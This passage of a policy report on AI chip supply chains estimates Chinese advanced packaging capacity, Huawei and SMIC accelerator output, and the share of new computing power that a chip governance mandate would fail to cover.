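The Foundry Due Diligence Rule might, on paper, apply to the Ascend dies that SMIC makes for Huawei under US authority over foreign-made chips, because the rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports. SMIC would then need a licence each time it delivered dies to Huawei.

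In practice, the US government could not enforce this, just as it could not enforce the Chip Security Act on Huawei's Ascend chips sold in China. Its main remaining leverage is over the equipment, spare parts and memory that Chinese chipmakers still need from abroad.

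## Packaging houses outside the approved list, including Chinese firms

SMIC can make a logic die for Huawei, but someone must package that die with memory before Huawei can sell an accelerator. If a mandate puts the governance feature in the package, coverage depends on who can do this work and how much of it happens at firms that refuse certification. Most of the evidence comes from company filings and trade reporting. Audited revenue figures are fairly reliable, but outsiders have tested few of the firms' claims about their technology.

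### What the packager has to do

Ordinary packaging connects one die to a small base and covers it in plastic. Most data-centre accelerators need 2.5D packaging, in which the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

The interposer is usually a slab of silicon with very fine wiring and vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A foundry can make one on an old process node such as 65 nanometres, so this step doesn't require SMIC's best machines. A bonding machine then places the logic die and the memory on the interposer, lining up solder bumps about a twentieth of a millimetre apart. Each HBM stack on an H100 has 1,024 data lines, all of which must connect. The packager fills the gaps with resin, mounts the interposer on a substrate (a small multilayer circuit board), adds a lid and tests the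 finished chip.

A bad joint is expensive because it can ruin everything else on the interposer. The H100 has one logic die and six memory positions. If each of the seven pieces goes on correctly with probability $y$, the share of good packages is $y^7$, which is 93 percent when $y$ is 0.99 and 70 percent when $y$ is 0.95. A packager with the right machines could therefore still waste about 30 percent of its customers' dies and memory while it learned to use them. Chinese packagers don't publish these yields.

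A designer can avoid 2.5D packaging by giving up HBM. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has an ordinary package with memory chips around it on the board, and it reads memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second, a little over half the H100's speed. Many more firms can do ordinary packaging than 2.5D, so a mandate that applied only to 2.5D packages would leave designers an obvious way to avoid it.

### Who does this work

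Ordinary packaging is a large business with many competitors. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) puts the combined revenue of the ten largest OSATs at $41.56 billion, with ASE taking nearly 45 percent. That share overstates ASE's position in packaging because its revenue includes a big electronics-assembly business. Packaging and testing brought in only about 61 percent of the group's revenue, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). SemiMedia's *Top 10 OSAT vendors post modest growth in 2024* ranks Amkor second with $6.32 billion, followed by JCET with $5 billion and Tongfu Microelectronics with $3.32 billion. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) estimates that firms based in Taiwan and China hold over 70 percent of the OSAT market.

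These rankings leave out TSMC, which does most of the packaging that accelerators need. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports investors' estimates that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Its OSAT partners could add another 50,000 to 60,000, which would give TSMC about 70 percent of the total. DIGITIMES forecast a similar split, with "CoWoS-like" packaging making up 28 percent of the year's capacity. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so the two estimates may agree partly because analysts rely on the same sources.

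CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates used by Epoch AI. If the 2026 estimates are right, it will almost double again. Much of the new capacity belongs to companies that would have a good chance of being certified under a mandate. TSMC, for instance, recently signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Wang 2026, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*). The wider Taiwanese industry is also expanding, with revenue at 24 listed packaging and testing firms up 27.1 percent in the first eight months of 2026 (Chen 2026, *Charts*).

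Epoch AI's figures also suggest an advantage to placing the feature in the package. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. An inspector would therefore see mostly accelerators at a CoWoS plant, but would have to find them among phone and laptop chips at a leading foundry.

### The Chinese firms

The table gives the main Chinese packagers and what is publicly known about their work on AI chips.

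| Firm | Packaging relevant to accelerators | Customers | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | 2.5D in mass production, 3D planned | One unnamed customer provides most revenue | China |
| JCET | Its own chiplet process, XDFOI, entering mass production | Chinese and foreign designers | China, South Korea, Singapore |
| Tongfu | Chiplet packaging | AMD is the most important | China, Malaysia |
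| Huatian | Mostly ordinary packaging | Mainly Chinese designers | China, Malaysia |

SJ Semiconductor matters most for accelerators, although it is the smallest of the four. SMIC and JCET set it up in 2014, and a Chinese state investment fund has also backed it. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that SMIC sold its stake in 2021 but still works closely with SJ. Packages that combine several chips brought in 5.3 percent of SJ's revenue in 2022 and more than 56 percent by mid-2025. TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) gives total revenue of 1.633 billion yuan in 2022 and 6.521 billion in 2025. If the mid-2025 share held for the whole year, revenue from these packages rose from less than 90 million yuan in 2022 to about 3.7 billion in 2025.

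TrendForce also reports that SJ had about 85 percent of China's 2.5D packaging market in 2024, and about 8 percent of the world's. These second-hand figures appeared around the time of SJ's share sale, when the company had an incentive to look dominant, so they deserve less confidence than its revenue figures.

One customer, which SJ calls only "customer A", provided 74.4 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025. Huawei is the obvious guess, since few other Chinese companies order advanced chips on that scale, but this is an inference.

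JCET is much larger but less specialised. It bought the Singaporean packager STATS ChipPAC in 2015, which gave it plants in Singapore and South Korea. *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026) describes a planned 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for AI processors, high-density memory and car electronics. The budget doesn't show how much of the plant will work on accelerators. JCET's plan to speed up mass production of XDFOI is similarly weak evidence, because it gives neither yields nor volumes.

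Tongfu bought a majority stake in AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016 and still packages AMD's processors. That continuing work is better evidence of skill than a company announcement, since AMD would notice if the packages failed. But TSMC does the hardest work of joining chips together for AMD's data-centre accelerators, so Tongfu's work for AMD doesn't show that it could replace TSMC. Huatian controls Unisem, a Malaysian packager, and has grown quickly, but there is little public evidence that it packages large accelerators.

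No good public evidence shows that Huawei runs its own accelerator packaging line. It has filed packaging patents, but these show only that its engineers work on the subject. An in-house line would be easy to miss because it would have no outside customers and no published accounts.

### Who is on the approved list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 24 approved packagers. Nine have headquarters in Taiwan, six in South Korea and five in the United States. The others are Shinko Electric of Japan, KESM of Malaysia, HT Micron of Brazil and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. None of the Chinese firms in the table is on the list.

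The approved list is a poor guide to who can package an accelerator. Ardentec and KESM, for example, are on it but mainly test chips. A company's absence from the list also doesn't imply that BIS distrusts it. King Yuan Electronics, a large Taiwanese testing firm, isn't listed but could apply.

A Chinese firm's plants outside China are also ineligible, because the ban covers any applicant with a Chinese parent. This excludes JCET's plants in Singapore and South Korea, and Tongfu's in Penang. Foreign ownership is otherwise acceptable. Abu Dhabi's state investment company owns most of GlobalFoundries, which is on the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved "OSAT" companies list* (2025), a listed company must tell BIS if control of it changes, and BIS can suspend or revoke its approval.

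The rule is looser about a listed company's plants inside China. A foundry can't vouch for chips it packaged there, but the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't place that restriction on approved packagers, so Amkor could apparently vouch for chips it packages in Shanghai. This matters little for export control, because a chip above the performance limits would still need a licence to enter China. It would matter more for a mandate, since inspectors would need China's permission to visit the Shanghai plant but not JCET's plant in Singapore. A mandate should therefore require certification of individual plants as well as companies, and could allow a Chinese-owned plant that let inspectors in.

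### Tools and materials

A packager also depends on specialised suppliers, many of them Japanese. Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film for high-end substrates, and a handful of firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make most of the substrates. Disco, also Japanese, leads in machines that thin and cut wafers. Besi of the Netherlands, ASMPT of Singapore and Hanmi of South Korea are important suppliers of bonding machines. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the equipment for testing advanced chips. Zeng reports that substrate costs are rising, which makes it harder for a newcomer to secure a supply.

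US rules restrict only part of this chain. The January 2025 rule covers sales to China of certain machines that etch through-silicon vias, and of software for designing several dies and their package together. Chinese toolmakers are trying to supply such equipment themselves. The AsiaAI.FYI newsletter *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) reports that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are expanding into packaging equipment, but this is weak evidence that their machines match foreign ones.

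An ordinary packager would probably need years to acquire the equipment and raise its yields. SJ already has a working line and customers, so its capacity is the main limit on how much extra work it could take. *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) reports that packaging and testing are becoming the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. While the bottleneck lasts, a foreign designer trying to avoid a certified packager would have to compete with Chinese designers for space. The shortage may not last long, because SJ has started building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for 3D packaging, which stacks dies (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*).

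### How much a packaging-stage mandate would miss

If SJ had 85 percent of Chinese 2.5D packaging and 8 percent of the world's, all Chinese packagers together had roughly $8/0.85$, or 9.4 percent, of the world total.

Their share of computing power was probably smaller. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses about 1.6 times as much logic silicon as the H100 for 80 percent of the speed, so it gets about half as much computing power from each square millimetre. If Chinese firms package a share $a$ of the silicon and get $e$ times as much computing power from it as everyone else, a mandate that they all refused would miss

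$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)}$$

of new computing power. With $a = 0.094$ and $e = 0.49$, this is about 5 percent.

That treats SJ's share of revenue as if it were a share of silicon. If Chinese packagers charge half as much for the same area, $a$ rises to 17 percent and the missing share to about 9 percent. A reasonable estimate of the missing share for 2024 is therefore 5 to 10 percent of the computing power in 2.5D packages. Accelerators in ordinary packages would add to the gap if the mandate didn't cover them. The share could have risen or fallen since then, because TSMC and the Chinese firms have both expanded a lot.

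Even if the mandate covered more than 90 percent of new accelerators worldwide, nearly all of those it missed would be on China's side of any treaty.

### If foreign customers required certification

Some evidence suggests that chip designers will change packagers to satisfy a list. In February 2025, Chinese designers were moving orders to ASE and Powertech because no Chinese packager had approval, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China's Order Shift* (2025). The report cites a Taiwanese newspaper and covers only the first few weeks, so it can't show how much work moved permanently. It also describes high-end packaging in China as blocked, which is too strong because the list could stop TSMC, but not SMIC, from sending dies to SJ.

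Tongfu is the firm most likely to accept certification at a foreign customer's request, because it would struggle to replace AMD's business. JCET also has a lot of foreign business to protect, but it could seek certification only for its plants in Singapore and South Korea and keep its new Shanghai plant for Chinese customers. To prevent this, AMD and other customers would have to insist that a packager certify every plant it owns, but Beijing might forbid Chinese firms to agree.

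Even certifying every Chinese packager except SJ would add little coverage at first. On the 2024 figures, those packagers did only 15 percent of the country's 2.5D work, so a gap of 7 percent of new computing power would shrink to about 6 percent. The gain would be larger if JCET's new plant took over work that would otherwise have gone to SJ.

Foreign customers have little influence over SJ if customer A is Chinese. SJ's foreign suppliers may have more. For example, Japan could make certification a condition of selling substrate film or test equipment, and HBM makers could do the same with memory. The threat would work best before SJ found Chinese replacements, but it would also give SJ a strong reason to look for them.

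## Estimates of how many accelerators SMIC and Huawei make

Packaging revenue gives only a rough idea of how much computing power a mandate would miss. A count of finished accelerators would be better, but no audited count exists. Analysts estimate output from factory capacity, dismantled chips, memory stocks, sales and official remarks. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 accelerators.

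### From wafers to accelerators

Suppose a foundry processes $W$ wafers a month, each with room for $D$ dies, and a share $Y$ of the dies work. A designer that puts $k$ dies in each accelerator then gets

$$N = \frac{W \times D \times Y}{k}$$

accelerators a month.

Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* does this sum with two figures from a CSIS report. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025, and only 20 percent of its dies worked fully. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which uses two of them, so

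$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 80 \times 0.20}{2} = 400{,}000\ \text{a month}.$$

That is 4.8 million a year, six times the highest estimate for 2025. This figure assumes that SMIC reached its target and used every advanced wafer for the 910C, and that Huawei had enough memory to finish all the chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that phone processors are better business for SMIC because their small dies yield better, so SMIC gives Ascends a fairly small part of its capacity. The paper's baseline scenario allocates at most 20,000 wafers a month to the Ascend.

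The table shows how many 910Cs a year the formula gives for different yields and wafer allocations.

| Yield | 5,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month | 50,000 wafers a month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.24 million | 0.96 million | 2.4 million |
| 20% | 0.48 million | 1.9 million | 4.8 million |
| 40% | 0.96 million | 3.8 million | 9.6 million |
| 60% | 1.4 million | 5.8 million | 14.4 million |

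Output is proportional to yield, so an analyst who assumes 40 percent instead of 20 gets twice as many chips from the same factory.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000, which implies that current capacity is about 20,000. It also puts SMIC's total capacity at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. If 45,000 of those wafers were at 7 nanometres and below, as Patel and colleagues estimate, little capacity would be left for older chips.

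Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects fall on the wafer at random with density $d$, a die of area $A$ has no defects with probability

$$Y = e^{-dA}.$$

Epoch AI uses this relationship to calculate that if a 137-square-millimetre phone processor yields 70 percent, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 12 percent. The 70 percent is an assumption, but the same defect density gives a yield of 18 percent for a 910C die, close to the CSIS figure.

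Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and the formula gives them a yield of 35 percent. A wafer has room for about 143 of these dies, of which about 50 work. That is enough for roughly 25 Ascend 950s, compared with seven 910Cs. Each 950 has about half the H100's speed and each 910C about 80 percent, so switching to the 950 more than doubles the computing power from each wafer.

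This helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip is slower than the one it replaces. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the slower chip may be a sign that Chinese foundries are struggling to make good accelerators in large numbers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. Both explanations can be true, but a slower chip doesn't mean total output will fall.

### The published estimates

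In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this with a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Bloomberg later reported Huawei's internal targets for 2026, which RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describe.

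| Source | Date | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | official statement, no published method | 200,000, all Chinese makers | none |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | leak | 300,000–400,000 | none |
| Bloomberg, via RCR Wireless | 2025 | Huawei's internal plan | about 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | stocks of dies and memory, factory capacity | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign memory |
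| McGuire | December 2025 | median and high scenarios | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 million or 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | memory supply and reported plans for 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 1.6 million in Huawei's plan are dies, and 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of them at two dies each. The remaining 400,000 dies would make at most 400,000 older single-die chips, so the plan amounts to no more than a million accelerators. Gulf News says the totals include dies Huawei already had in stock, so they don't measure what SMIC would make that year.

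The two highest figures for 2025 are close but not independent. Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on estimates by other analysts. McGuire describes 800,000 as twice the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher figure three months earlier.

In September 2026, Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The standard system has 384 chips, so this would be at least 384,000 910Cs if every system were full-sized. The deployments cover more than one year, so they don't disprove the Commerce Department's figure for 2025, but they fit the higher estimates better. About 800,000 is probably the best single figure for 2025, though half that is still possible.

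None of these counts shows how many dies SMIC made. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Huawei's output to date at roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million dies. TSMC alone could have supplied all of them. McGuire also raises this possibility, but Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some. Huawei's sales will become a useful indicator of SMIC's yield only as the stock of TSMC dies runs out in 2026.

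### The target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs

Epoch AI divides its 2026 estimate into 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. It calculates the 910C and 950DT figures from the memory available to Huawei, and takes the 950PR figure from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's planned shipments.

The same number appears in a research note summarised on 30 November by CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026). The note calls it the target for the full year and says that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving ahead with test orders. Both reports therefore lead back to a plan, not to a count of deliveries. (Wccftech's 750,000 is an older figure about the 910C and has nothing to do with this target.)

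Epoch AI sees some support for its estimate in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But that figure is also Huawei's expectation, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. If Huawei shipped 500,000 950PRs instead of 750,000, the year's total would fall to 1.25 million chips, and their combined computing power would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 750,000.

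The 950DT may be a bigger problem for the estimate because, according to the note summarised by CFi.CN, it will ship in large numbers only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If all 320,000 of these chips slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.2 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales figures also point towards a lower number of 950DTs. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, which is an average of $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for around $20,000. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which seems low. If Huawei sold no 950DTs, the same revenue would average about $10,000 across the other chips. This is only a rough check, because nobody outside Huawei knows the prices its large customers pay.

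### Huawei's road map

Huawei updated its chip release plans at its annual conference on 17 September 2026. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, notes that the 960DT's date is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. Huawei also promised new chips every year until 2029.

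| Chip | Timing | Foundry for the logic dies | Speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ascend 910C | on sale | TSMC and SMIC | about 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | in mass production since early 2026 | SMIC | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | volume shipments in late 2026 or early 2027 | SMIC | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | SMIC, expected | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | SMIC, expected | about 2 |

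Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and 960 on the same process, N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, which the 970 will probably use, should be only 20 percent denser. Most of the planned fourfold increase in speed from the 950 to the 970 will therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

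Under the new dates, one of McGuire's arguments no longer holds. Using the 2025 road map, he wrote that Huawei would have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. The 960DT, due in early 2027, should match the H200's 8-bit speed and have twice its memory speed. A launch date is weak evidence of production volume, though. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the same event that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

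Huawei probably still outsells Nvidia in China. Its sales are expected to be $12 billion, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips there last quarter, or $9.6 billion at an annual rate. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 percent. Tom's Hardware's headline overstates Nvidia's decline by putting its share at zero.

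### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

ChinaTalk attributes 904,000 H100-equivalents of computing power to Chinese designers so far, about 78 percent of it to Huawei. The other designers have sold large numbers of chips, but most of those chips are much slower.

| Designer | Chips to date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
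| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

Cambricon has the most ambitious published target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, it aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. That is almost three times as many as it had sold before, and would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the average speed of its earlier chips. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, mentions reported deals with Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance, so Cambricon probably has enough demand. But only about one in five of its dies meets its specification, and it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. If SMIC gives more wafers to one of them, the other may get fewer, leaving total production outside a mandate almost unchanged.

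The smaller designers' foundries are harder to identify. MetaX says its C600, in mass production since May, uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process, but Ma's report of this in the state-run *Global Times* doesn't name the foundry. Several of these companies used TSMC in the past, so ChinaTalk's 904,000 is a count of Chinese-designed chips and overstates the number made by Chinese foundries.

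### The share a mandate would miss

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. A mandate would also cover chips from Google, AMD and Amazon, and Huawei's share of that larger total is smaller. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia provided 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped by the five largest makers, and Huawei 2.9 percent, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If Nvidia has the same share in 2026, the world total would be about 35 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's share would be 2.5 percent.

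Adding the other Chinese designers brings the total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents if Huawei keeps 78 percent of Chinese output, or about 1.5 million if its share drops to 60 percent because Cambricon and Alibaba grow faster. A mandate that reached every foundry outside China and none inside it would therefore miss roughly 3 to 4 percent of the computing power made in 2026, or about 5 percent with Epoch AI's upper limit for Huawei.

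China's share of the chips already in use is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and ChinaTalk uses a later figure of 20 million. Chinese-designed chips would be 4.5 to 6 percent of these totals, near the bottom of the range estimated from packaging revenue for 2024.

China has much more computing power than it makes. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

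| Source of the computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

The last two figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China made for itself.

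Imported, smuggled and rented chips come mostly from companies that would probably be certified, so later generations of them would carry the feature. Only the first row measures what a mandate would miss at the factory. TrendForce forecasts that chips from Chinese designers will make up 79 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. If that is right, a mandate could cover about 96 percent of the world's new computing power but only about a fifth of China's.

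### How fast the rest of the world grows

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. Chinese output has to grow as fast to keep its share. Huawei's 805,000 chips in 2025 came to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, so even the 880,000 H100-equivalents estimated for 2026 would be 1.6 times the 2025 figure.

Memory is likely to limit Huawei's production for the next two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's.

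A separate estimate starts from SMIC's own plans. If SMIC reaches 100,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, uses a quarter of them for accelerators like the 950, and has all the memory it needs, it would make 7.5 million chips a year at 25 per wafer, or 3.8 million H100-equivalents. If the world total grows 2.5-fold, from 35 million H100-equivalents to about 88 million, the uncovered share would still be only about 4 percent.

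The outlook for 2030 depends far more on growth in the rest of the world. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC's goal for that year is half a million wafers a month. Under the same assumptions, that would yield about 19 million H100-equivalents. This is around 1 percent of the world total if the total keeps growing at its present rate, but about 11 percent if its growth slows to 1.5 times a year from 2026. A shortage of electricity in the United States could therefore widen the coverage gap by slowing that growth, even if SMIC made no more than it planned.

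### The disagreement over equipment controls

McGuire expects equipment controls to keep China's share small. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power. IFP, another Washington think tank, also argues that the controls prevent Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. Both use this argument to oppose selling better Nvidia chips to China, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But the production estimates mostly support them for the next few years.

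Those who expect faster growth note that SMIC has often done better than the controls were meant to allow. In 2020, the US government tried to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nanometres and below, but SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains that the restriction applied to equipment "uniquely required" for those chips, and hardly any equipment was. A factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14-nanometre machines to make 7-nanometre chips. More recently, two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought the kind of machines SMIC needed after telling American suppliers that they would make only older chips, according to CSIS findings quoted by Wccftech. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow Huawei and SMIC but not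 stop them.

A calculation by Patel and colleagues supports the fast-growth view. They calculated that with unlimited memory, Chinese foundries could have supplied enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s or about 10 percent of world production. They also report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022, and that factories they believe it owns could eventually produce more than SMIC. A mandate would then need Huawei's cooperation as a manufacturer as well as a designer.

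The two sides disagree less about this decade than they seem to. Patel and colleagues also expected memory to keep output low in 2026, and McGuire's high scenario allows for 4 million Huawei chips in 2027. They differ mainly about the 2030s. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique TSMC uses to print its smallest features. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030 either, and without them it thinks SMIC will stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or above for the rest of the decade.

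Evidence from 2027 could settle the nearer-term question. A teardown of the 950DT or 960DT would show who made the dies and how large they are. If Huawei has returned to dies of 600 square millimetres or more and still ships hundreds of thousands of chips a quarter, SMIC's yield must have improved a lot. If the 960DT is announced on time but is hard to buy, McGuire's view will look stronger, unless a memory shortage is the cause. Huawei stockpiling finished logic dies, as it was in 2025, would suggest such a shortage.

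Equipment orders give an earlier warning, because a foundry has to install machines months before it sells the chips they make. Epoch AI reports that Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. That suggests Chinese firms are preparing to stack and join more dies, but it doesn't show how many good dies they will have. Deliveries of lithography machines and spare parts to SMIC and to the factories linked to Huawei would be the most useful figures for estimating that.

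## Systems built from many weaker or older chips

A buyer who can't get fast accelerators can connect a larger number of slow ones. If this works well, it offers an obvious way round a mandate limited to advanced process nodes. Systems built from Huawei's 7-nanometre chips have trained large models, but most claims about older nodes concern chips that nobody has built.

### Why more chips can replace better ones

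Training a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work is easy to divide. Each chip can process different text and calculate how the model should change, after which the chips average their results. If a model is too large for one chip, different chips can hold different parts of it. The useful speed of the whole system is

$$S = N \times R \times u,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ is the peak speed of each, and $u$ is the utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful work. A buyer can make up for a low $R$ by raising $N$, as long as $u$ doesn't fall too far.

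Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from one another. Ordinary servers connect eight accelerators with fast links, but the links between servers are much slower. Communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in a conventional 100,000-chip cluster, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei's own conference report as copied by the Chinese business site 财经网. Nvidia and Huawei both try to reduce this time by connecting many more chips with fast links. Huawei calls such a group a SuperPoD or supernode.

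A system with more chips also fails more often. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). That is about one failure per 2,100 chip-days, so a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips would have a failure about every half hour. After a failure, the run usually has to restart from its last saved copy.

### CloudMatrix 384 beside Nvidia's NVL72

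Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is from the same period, though Nvidia has since announced faster systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ |
| HBM | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
| Total memory speed | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power draw | 559 kW | 145 kW |

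The performance and power figures are estimates from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), as tabulated in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The Nvidia power figure is probably about right, since Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives 1.2 megawatts as the power data centres should allow for a block of eight such racks, or 150 kilowatts each.

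Huawei's system has more computing power and far more memory, but it needs 2.3 times as much electricity per operation and almost ten times as many racks for the same computing power. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers to carry data between chips. Nvidia designed a 256-GPU system with optical links in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. Huawei has more reason to accept those drawbacks because it can't buy better chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie also argue that China is short of silicon but not of electricity.

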